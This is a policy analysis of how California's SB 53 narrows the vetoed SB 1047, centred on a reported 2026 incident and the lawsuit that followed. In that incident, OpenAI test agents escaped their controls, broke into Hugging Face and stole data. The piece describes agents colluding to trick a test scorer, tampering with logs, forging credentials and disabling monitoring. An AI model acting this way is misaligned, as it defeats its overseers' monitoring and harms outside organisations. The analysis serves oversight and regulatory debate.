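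The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous. It claims that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

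OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. He told the Associated Press that this included detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

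The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition claim could still rely on SB 53, because such a claim can rest on a breach of another law. Some allegations resemble SB 53 violations, in particular that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The first would fall under SB 53 only if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or the framework, and the second only if the policies were part of the framework.

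The older laws have advantages for the state, which can ask a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A public nuisance claim also does not depend on what OpenAI promised. The state argues that unsafe testing puts so many outsiders at risk that its benefits to society cannot justify it, IBTimes UK reports. Reasonable care involves a similar weighing of risks and benefits. If the argument succeeds, a court could use nuisance law to impose some of the care that SB 1047 would have required, though only after an attack and probably after years of litigation.

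The fines are hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. Eighty violations would cost them $400,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counted as a violation, the total would be $3.5 million. If every customer who received a misleading assurance counted as one, the total could be far larger.

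The state might have had a stronger case under SB 1047, but it would not have been certain to win. Breaking into another company's systems could well have counted as harm to property or theft, which would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the model's training cost. But the Attorney General would first have had to prove a violation. The ban on using a dangerous model did not apply to reasonable evaluation, and the catch-all duty of care covered only unreasonable risks of critical harm. To rely on that duty, the state would have had to show that the testing could have led to something much worse than the attack itself.

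The investigation also shows how much the state depends on a company's cooperation. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Under SB 1047, the office could have started with the full safety protocol and, after the first audit, the auditor's report.

Other authorities are also using their general powers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general is leading 15 states in seeking information about the attack. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

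By early December 2026, there were no public reports of a fine under section 22757.15. The law was less than a year old, so this is weak evidence of how strictly the state will enforce it. But the largest case so far appears to rely on laws that California already had when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

### Fines in New York and the European Union

New York also reduced its proposed penalties. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

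New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is the same as California's, but its maximum for repeat violations is three times as high, at $3 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 79 minutes. New York's attorney general also has a general power to seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law, which could serve the same purpose as California's Unfair Competition Law.

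Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% is $600 million. That is twice SB 1047's maximum for a repeat violation with a $1 billion model and 600 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

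## What else did SB 53 narrow, and what did it add?

Under SB 53, the state relies heavily on companies to report their own serious incidents, and it can't punish violations it doesn't know about. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given companies less time to report and covered many more events. SB 53 also dropped the board that would have kept the rules up to date, the duties that began before training, and whistleblower protection for most staff. It goes further than SB 1047 in other areas.

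### What counts as an incident

Section 22602(c) of the text the California Legislature passed in 2024 defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- a covered model acts on its own, other than at a user's request;
- the model's weights escape, or someone steals, misuses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorised access to them;
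- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

SB 53 calls its reportable event a critical safety incident. Section 22757.11(d), in the text on GovBuddy, also lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
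- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. CalMatters omits it when describing the law's high bar for reports. Earlier drafts set a lower bar. According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limiting some categories to actual harm was one of the changes made to satisfy opponents.

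Because of this restriction, if a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and does nothing visible with them, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft. By the time somebody is hurt, it may be too late to do anything about the copy. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which the theft of a dangerous model almost certainly would.

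SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Its 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model escaped its developer's control and interfered with a hospital's equipment, the developer would probably have no duty under SB 53 to warn anybody until a patient was hurt, unless the model's behaviour fit the deception category of critical safety incident.

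### The Hugging Face attack under SB 1047

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of both definitions. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and took private data and code, apparently in search of answers to their test tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. Both models were presumably large enough for either bill to cover.

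The attack easily fits two of SB 1047's four routes, since the agents acted in ways nobody had asked for and important controls failed. OpenAI was only testing the models, but that would not have mattered, because the bill's reporting duty had no exception for reasonable evaluation, unlike its ban on using a dangerous model.

It is harder to say whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a danger without adding to it. Hugging Face said the agents reached no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", but that could describe a risk that already existed.

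The Attorney General could have replied that the agents were more dangerous during the attack than they had been in confinement. Hundreds of unsupervised agents with advanced hacking skills gained administrator-level access at a company that distributes AI models to many others. They could have done much wider damage by accident or with a different goal. SB 1047 required only an increase in the risk of a critical harm, even if that harm remained unlikely. The attack probably met the definition, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether it "demonstrably" increased the risk.

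### The same attack under SB 53

SB 53's harm categories fit the attack poorly. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing Hugging Face has reported comes close to the scale of a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state could still argue that the attack was "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", because SB 53 lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control as routes to catastrophe. But it is hard to see how such a risk has materialised before harm on that scale occurs.

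The deception category is more promising for the state. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents worked together for days to trick the test's automated scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

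OpenAI has several possible answers. In its report, it accepts that agents tried to deceive the scorer but says it found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Agents also tried to manipulate the record of their actions, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. A scorer may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", because it measures how well a model performs and does not restrain the model.

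The state could argue that the statute covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which may include failed attempts. Agents also forged credentials to get into OpenAI's own systems, which looks much more like deception aimed at a control. The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably would not help OpenAI, because these tests measured hacking skill, not willingness to deceive the company. The state would still have to prove that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The arguments on that point would be much the same as under SB 1047, but with a higher damage threshold.

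OpenAI therefore has a reasonable argument that SB 53 did not require it to report the incident. Yet OpenAI itself describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack together. A reporting law is probably too narrow if it is unclear whether it covers such an event.

### When was a report due?

On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably involved in the attack. If the attack was reportable, SB 1047 would have required a report by 23 July, and SB 53 required one by 4 August. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have led to earlier disclosure. Announcing an incident online does not satisfy a duty to report it to a state agency, but the announcement did mean the state knew.

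But SB 1047's clock might have started much earlier, because it would have run from when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, even without confirmation. OpenAI's report describes several earlier points when staff noticed something. The table gives the deadline for each, assuming that what they noticed was reportable.

| What OpenAI's staff had found | Date | SB 1047 deadline | SB 53 deadline |
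|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Suspicious network activity, traced to a cybersecurity test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents' administrator-level takeover of an internal system | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

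The difference between the two deadlines matters most for the discovery on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline would have expired three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, while a 15-day deadline would have expired a week after it ended.

OpenAI might not have reported the discovery even under SB 1047. The compromised system belonged to the company, which could easily have decided that losing control of an internal software store did not raise the risk of mass casualties. The Attorney General's office also couldn't have done much in three days, since only a judge could have ordered a shutdown.

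The duty could still have helped by forcing a decision inside the company. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. A legal duty to report such events within 72 hours would have given OpenAI's lawyers and executives a reason to ask about them sooner. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

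Most of the evidence about those warnings comes from OpenAI itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their independent account therefore starts two days after the most important alert.

### Did OpenAI report the attack to the state?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed whether OpenAI had reported the attack to the Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders cannot easily check, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act. The Office must produce an annual report on incidents from 2027, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so it may not settle the question.

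SB 1047 would have required developers to send the reports to the Attorney General, who would also have enforced the bill, and it did not make the reports confidential. Ordinary exceptions for investigations might still have kept many of them from the public. Under SB 53, the Office may, but need not, share reports with other agencies. The Office may also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require them to send anything to California.

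Attorney General Rob Bonta has had trouble finding out about other incidents. When he sued OpenAI in November, he said the company had not provided detailed information on dozens of them, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, according to the complaint, but had told investigators of more than 80, IBTimes UK notes. The public therefore did not know about at least 50, although some may have been trivial.

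Other cases from 2026 raise the same problem. CalMatters reports that Anthropic's agents also broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI and third parties have identified attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face, including alleged unauthorised access to government databases of sensitive health information. A breach of medical records can do serious harm without injuring anyone, so SB 53 would require a report only if the deception category applied. SB 1047 might not have covered such a breach either, unless the failure of control behind it raised the risk of far worse harm.

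A case from October fits SB 53 better. OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's complaint as described by the Associated Press. The agents interfered directly with oversight, outside any test designed to make them do so. The state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased and that the agents used deception, since an agent can disable monitoring without deceiving anyone.

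### The case for a high bar

Requiring a report of every escape has drawbacks. If one company has more than 80 incidents, officials who receive a report on each may overlook the important ones. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued another two hours. The failure was embarrassing but is hard to connect with mass casualties. SB 1047's risk test might have excluded it, though companies worried about penalties might have reported such events anyway.

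A longer deadline also gives a company time to find out what happened. OpenAI took 37 days from 20 July to publish its full technical account, and a report written after 72 hours would have been short on detail and perhaps wrong. But even an incomplete report can warn other potential victims. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report later, which would work just as well with a shorter deadline.

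*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer and colleagues, treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53, and concludes that the state must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Newsom's September 2026 order to widen the definition suggests that he had reached the same view. A lower threshold would probably need a sorting system, which neither bill had. Such a system could require brief notices for near misses and full reports for the worst cases.

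### The board and the power to update rules

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

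Each year, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations on computing thresholds and audits, along with guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, all subject to the board's approval. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, which could have set out more specific requirements under their duties. Over time, this might have answered the complaint that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for frontier AI. Similar guidance could have explained which near misses to report, but the first edition was not due until January 2027, too late for the summer of 2026.

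The board's independence would have been limited because its members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. A governor who disliked a proposed regulation could have removed five of the nine members.

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the Legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The list of definitions it can address includes those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not that of a critical safety incident. This is still a wider scope than under SB 1047, which let its agency change definitions itself, but only the amounts of computing power in them.

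Leaving changes to the Legislature has some merit, because elected members decide whom the law covers and companies cannot quietly persuade an agency to raise the thresholds. But it is slow. If legislators act on the January 2027 recommendations with an ordinary bill that year, the change will normally take effect in January 2028, when the thresholds will be more than two years old.

SB 53 also overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, could not require a company to report near misses of this kind to the city. SB 1047 had no such provision.

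### Before training and inside the company

SB 1047 required cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before the first training run. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training a frontier model. An established large developer will already have a framework that also applies to its next model. SB 53 therefore gives up the most protection with newcomers, which can begin training without a safety plan.

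Events in 2026 suggest that training itself can be dangerous. OpenAI's investigation found that agents tried to get around their network restrictions during training runs in May, two months before the attack. In one of the runs that produced the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. A rule that applies only at release would come too late for a model like this, which OpenAI did not intend to release.

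SB 1047's pre-training duties might not have prevented this either. Its cybersecurity provision mainly covered outsiders gaining access to the model, rather than the model escaping. The state would have had to argue, under the catch-all duty of care, that a careful developer would have isolated its training environment better.

SB 1047 required developers to assess a model and put safeguards in place, and it banned them from using a model if the risk was unreasonable. These rules also covered internal use beyond training and reasonable evaluation. OpenAI says a small number of its staff used the research model for internal research. If that work went beyond testing the model, all of these rules would have applied.

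The cybersecurity tests are less clear-cut. OpenAI would have relied on the exception for evaluation, which covered only "reasonable" evaluation. The tests resumed on 7 July, two days after staff had discovered the takeover of an internal system. The state could have argued that resuming them was not reasonable. OpenAI could have answered that it had first blocked the known weaknesses, and that the agents later found a different weakness.

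SB 53 addresses internal use through reporting. It adds summaries of internal-use risk, which large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 1047 required no regular report on internal use, and it required an annual compliance statement only while a model was in commercial or public use. The state can now learn about powerful models that the public may never see.

A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its own framework. The summaries are also due only every three months by default. The first attempt described in OpenAI's report took place on 8 May and the attack ended 66 days later, on 13 July, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two summaries.

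### Who can blow the whistle

SB 1047 protected any employee of a developer, whatever their job. It also protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers whose work involved the risk of critical harm. They could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk even if nobody was breaking the law.

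SB 53's new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that agents had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An engineer on such a team whose job is to train models rather than manage their risks would probably not be covered.

That engineer would still have some protection. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and SB 53 preserves it. But SB 53 imposes few safety duties, so many dangerous practices do not violate it, and an engineer who reports one to the state may have no protection under either law. By dropping SB 1047's duties, California also reduced what its general whistleblower law would have covered.

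In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is fair for most employees and for contractors, but too strong for the safety staff who do qualify.

Those staff have better remedies than SB 1047 spelled out. If they show that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, considering whether the dismissal will deter colleagues from speaking up, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Employees who win can also recover their legal fees. SB 1047 mentioned only temporary court orders under existing law and a penalty the Attorney General could seek.

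California's general whistleblower law already has similar remedies for people who report illegal conduct. The main gain from SB 53 is that safety staff can also use these remedies after reporting a serious danger that involves no illegal conduct. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. SB 1047 required one too, but opened it to all employees and to contractors' staff working on covered models.

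### Reports at release and false statements

SB 1047 would have made developers publish their safety protocols and audit reports, but it would not have required them to publish anything about each new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Leading companies were already publishing similar documents, usually called system cards or model cards, and can use them to comply, so for those companies the law mainly makes it illegal to stop publishing them. If a developer redacts part of a report, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. SB 1047 limited the grounds for redaction but did not require an explanation.

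The report is due when a developer makes the model available to a third party, so models used only internally do not need one. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed a report when it was released, but the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements is also stronger than SB 1047's. SB 1047 prohibited such statements only if they concerned the safety protocol and violated another state law, so the ban added very little. SB 53 prohibits such statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, even if they violate no other law, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

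The ban does not require a company to volunteer bad news. A developer that has had 80 incidents and publishes an accurate description of 27 has not necessarily misled anyone, though it may have if it implies that there were only 27. Incident reporting is supposed to address such omissions, but SB 53 probably does not require a report for most of those incidents.

### A reporting channel for the public

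SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. SB 1047 had no such requirement, though anyone could have written to the Attorney General.

Public reports could be valuable because victims sometimes notice an attack before the developer does. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. But the same narrow definition applies to public reports, and the Office is not required to review them. The form must ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have answered either question with confidence, because it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

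## Which omissions matter most for catastrophic risk?

SB 53 dropped or weakened more than a dozen provisions of SB 1047, and some of them would have done much more than others to prevent a catastrophe. Four questions help to sort them:

- Would the provision have acted before the catastrophe?
- Would it have bound the person or company creating the risk?
- Does something else, such as another law or a company's commercial interest, already do the same work?
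- Could the state have discovered a violation and done something about it?

A company pays damages only after a catastrophe, whereas a near-miss report could give warning of one, since a small incident may happen well before a large one. Checks on data centre customers would not cover a developer that owns its data centre. Requiring a shutdown capability would add little, because companies already have reasons to be able to switch off their own servers.

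The last question is hard to answer for one provision at a time. The Attorney General could not have asked a judge to stop a dangerous release without first learning about the danger, and SB 1047's audits and test records would have helped reveal it. The ratings below therefore assume the whole bill was in force.

The table rates the main provisions against four routes to catastrophe. "High" means no serious weakness on any of the four questions, "medium" means one, and "low" means several, or that the provision would have done little about the problem. The last column gives separate ratings for the theft of model weights and for a developer the state does not know about. These ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could move many of them one step up or down.

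| Omitted provision | Released model helps make a weapon | Autonomous cyberattack | Loss of control inside a developer | Weight theft / unknown developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk, with court orders | High | Medium | Medium | Low / low |
| Duty of reasonable care | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low / low |
| Annual audit | Medium | Medium | High | High / low |
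| Near-miss reports within 72 hours | Low | High | High | High / low |
| Cybersecurity before training | Low | Low | Low | High / low |
| Full shutdown capability | Low | Medium | Medium | Low / low |
| Wider whistleblower protection | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium / medium |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Low | Low | Low | Low / medium |
| Fines and damages | Low | Medium | Low | Low / low |

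Whistleblower protection rates medium throughout because an insider might reveal any of these dangers, but nobody can count on one coming forward.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, switching it off after release does not take back the instructions somebody already has. The last good chance to prevent harm is just before release, when SB 1047's ban would have applied. SB 53 has no equivalent. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, points out that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it is already selling and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. A company does have that duty if its own framework promises to reduce the risk.

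The ban would have been difficult to enforce, but the state would have had the developer's protocol, its test records and an auditor's report to work from. The ban would have helped less if a developer outside California's jurisdiction offered a similar model.

An auditor could have confirmed that the company ran its tests for weapons risks, but few could have judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so the audit rates only medium here. Incident reports rate low because a person who secretly uses a model to make a weapon may leave no sign that the developer could detect.

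Cyberattacks tend to give more warning. The victim may detect the intrusion, and other companies can repair the same weakness once they hear about it, so an early report is very useful. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, notes that AI models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. It predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

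The release ban is weaker against cyberattacks because the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender fix it. A judge would therefore have had more trouble ruling that releasing a model with those skills was unreasonable. Fines and damages work somewhat better against cyberattacks than against the other routes to catastrophe, because small attacks happen far more often than catastrophes, and a developer that has paid for several of them has a reason to prevent a big one.

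### Loss of control, theft and unknown developers

When a model escapes control inside the company that built it, outsiders may see no sign of it. SB 1047's ban did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and its duty of care covered only unreasonable risks of critical harm. In these cases the state mainly lacks information, which audits and near-miss reports would have supplied. Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, accusing it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), though the company told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office.

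An annual audit could easily have missed a particular escape, but auditors could have checked whether staff who noticed one knew whom to tell and whether anyone had the authority to stop the test.

Theft of model weights differs in that the company is also a victim, so it has a commercial reason to guard them. That reason is too weak, because most of the loss would fall on others if a stolen model helped to kill thousands of people. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model may still have some safeguards, but someone with full control of it can train them away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to civilisation, said in the same story that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. SB 1047 would have required strong security before training, an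 audit of that security and a prompt report if it failed.

None of these would have done much about a developer that did not disclose its model, since the state could not have audited a company it did not know was training one. Customer checks at computing clusters might have exposed the developer, though a careful one could have avoided them by splitting the work between providers.

A model might also be dangerous but too cheap to train for SB 1047 to cover. Critics warned that the computing threshold would miss small, efficient models while catching routine ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, if training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million now, training an equally capable one 16 months later would take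 half as many operations and cost about $70 million, below SB 1047's minimum of $100 million. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the minimum cost, so losing its power to update the threshold matters less than it first appears.

### Which gaps do other people consider most serious?

People who have examined SB 53 most often complain that nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their own frameworks. ARI lists verification first among four gaps and expects the state to catch only fairly egregious violations without it. The law firm Akerman also notes that California and New York lack routine checks, while Illinois requires annual audits.

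The other three gaps on ARI's list are that SB 53 sets no minimum standards, has no way to keep itself up to date and provides for no emergency response. The complaint about updating concerns a future federal law more than California's. The California Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 fairly easily, whereas Congress may take years to change a law that everyone agrees is out of date. ARI also quotes Newsom as admitting that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

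At a conference in Washington in February 2026, Scott Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, though it was too soon to judge how well it worked. He also predicted that audits could return under the next governor, Broadband Breakfast reports. Woodside defended SB 53's disclosure rules as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators target later laws better.

*Trust but Verify* likewise lists remaining tasks for California, including better assessment, fuller incident reports, and a response to AI systems that could design their own successors. Its summary does not call for a release ban or wider liability. Two of its writers, Singer and Cuéllar (now at Anthropic), also worked on the 2025 study behind SB 53, so they were assessing an approach they had recommended. One of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, now works for OpenAI.

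The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 proposed state standards, a shutdown power, and a requirement that auditors give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. That last requirement goes further than SB 1047, under which the Attorney General would have had to ask for the full report. In support of this system, the recommendations' coauthors told CalMatters that auditors trained to look for catastrophic risks could later examine AI for other harms.

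Some analysts do not regard the omissions as losses. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Reason Foundation, which favours free markets, considers SB 1047 heavy-handed and SB 53 a better first step. According to Tran, several opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic. They included Andreessen Horowitz partner Martin Casado, Harvard researcher Ben Brooks, and Ball, by then a former White House adviser.

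AEI's point about speed is a good argument against detailed technical rules. It is weaker against the duty of reasonable care, which would have changed along with industry practice, and it hardly applies to an audit of whether a company did what it promised.

People agree more about audits than about anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California laws on AI auditors, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so the companies gave up little by supporting them. But Anthropic also backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, and OpenAI backed a narrower version of it.

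### How the order depends on the premises

The four questions don't cover the burden a provision would impose, and people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much burden is justified.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. Suppose also that a release ban would halve the yearly chance of catastrophe but cost the public $1 billion by delaying products, while audits would reduce that chance by only a twentieth and cost $20 million.

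If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 each year, the ban prevents $5 billion of harm on average and the audits prevent $500 million. Both are worth having, and the ban does far more good. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the ban prevents $500 million of harm, half its cost. The audits prevent $50 million, still more than twice their cost.

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and near should therefore rank the release ban first, along with the court orders that would have enforced it before anyone was hurt. Audits and incident reports take time to produce evidence, and legislators take longer to act on it. If a dangerous release may be only months away, the state needs a way to stop it now. AI Special Session makes a similar argument for an immediate cap on AI systems that do AI research, whereas the state's own report would hold the power to impose one in reserve.

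Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or has no idea how likely it is, may still want audits and near-miss reports, because they are worth their cost in both versions of the example and would help show which version is closer to the truth. This person could leave compensation to ordinary negligence law and reconsider the ban if new evidence suggested a higher risk.

Opponents who expected SB 1047 to do harm would put a much higher cost on the ban. If it cost $10 billion a year, the ban would not be worth having even if the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100. These opponents might worry about developers withholding useful open models, or lawyers blocking releases that a court would have allowed. Neither side can settle the argument with the figures available, because both these costs and the chance of a catastrophe are hard to measure.

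Reason Foundation warns that SB 53's quarterly risk summaries could turn into "bureaucratic sludge" if companies file them when nothing has changed and the state does not analyse them. A broader duty to report near misses would add more reports, and would be useful only if the Office of Emergency Services has staff who can pick out the few that matter.

### Did leading developers already do most of this?

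An optimist could argue that none of the omissions mattered much. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Journalists and researchers watch all five closely. Most leading developers already published safety policies and reports on new models, if inconsistently. According to Transformer, most of them, though not Meta, had also signed the European Union's code of practice, which obliges them to write such documents.

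The optimist can also argue that SB 1047's other requirements would have added lawyers and paperwork to things that responsible companies were doing anyway. Companies that run their own models can already shut them down, and Ya Libnan describes Newsom's position on a kill switch as matching what the leading laboratories were working towards. Companies also hire outside testers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. AI companies already protect their model weights because the weights are worth billions.

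OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack supports some of this. It publicly disclosed its agents' involvement the day after it linked them to the attack, published a long technical account and gave outside investigators access, though no law clearly required any of these steps. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI also created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

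OpenAI's conduct before the attack is harder to reconcile with the argument. Staff had noticed about seven weeks earlier that agents had forbidden internet access, and the tests continued. In August, OpenAI wrote that capable agents could get around technical controls "without proper safeguards", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). According to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint, the company reported that agents had been able to disable monitoring, and a month later it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

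Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete, since OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the losses of control it admitted to the state. A company can also drop a voluntary commitment when competition makes it hard to keep, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. Practice varies between companies too, and Tran notes that xAI drew criticism for opaque safety testing while Anthropic was publishing detailed assessments.

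These failures do not prove that SB 1047 would have done better, because OpenAI could have used the bill's evaluation exception and its definition of an incident to dispute whether its requirements applied. Bonta's lawsuit also shows that older laws can address some of these failures. Engadget reports that the suit would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. But the state did not sue until four months after the attack.

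The optimist's argument is therefore most convincing about shutdown, since companies have a commercial reason to be able to shut down their models. It is weakest on audits and near-miss reports, because a company gains little by giving the state evidence of its own mistakes.

### A ranking

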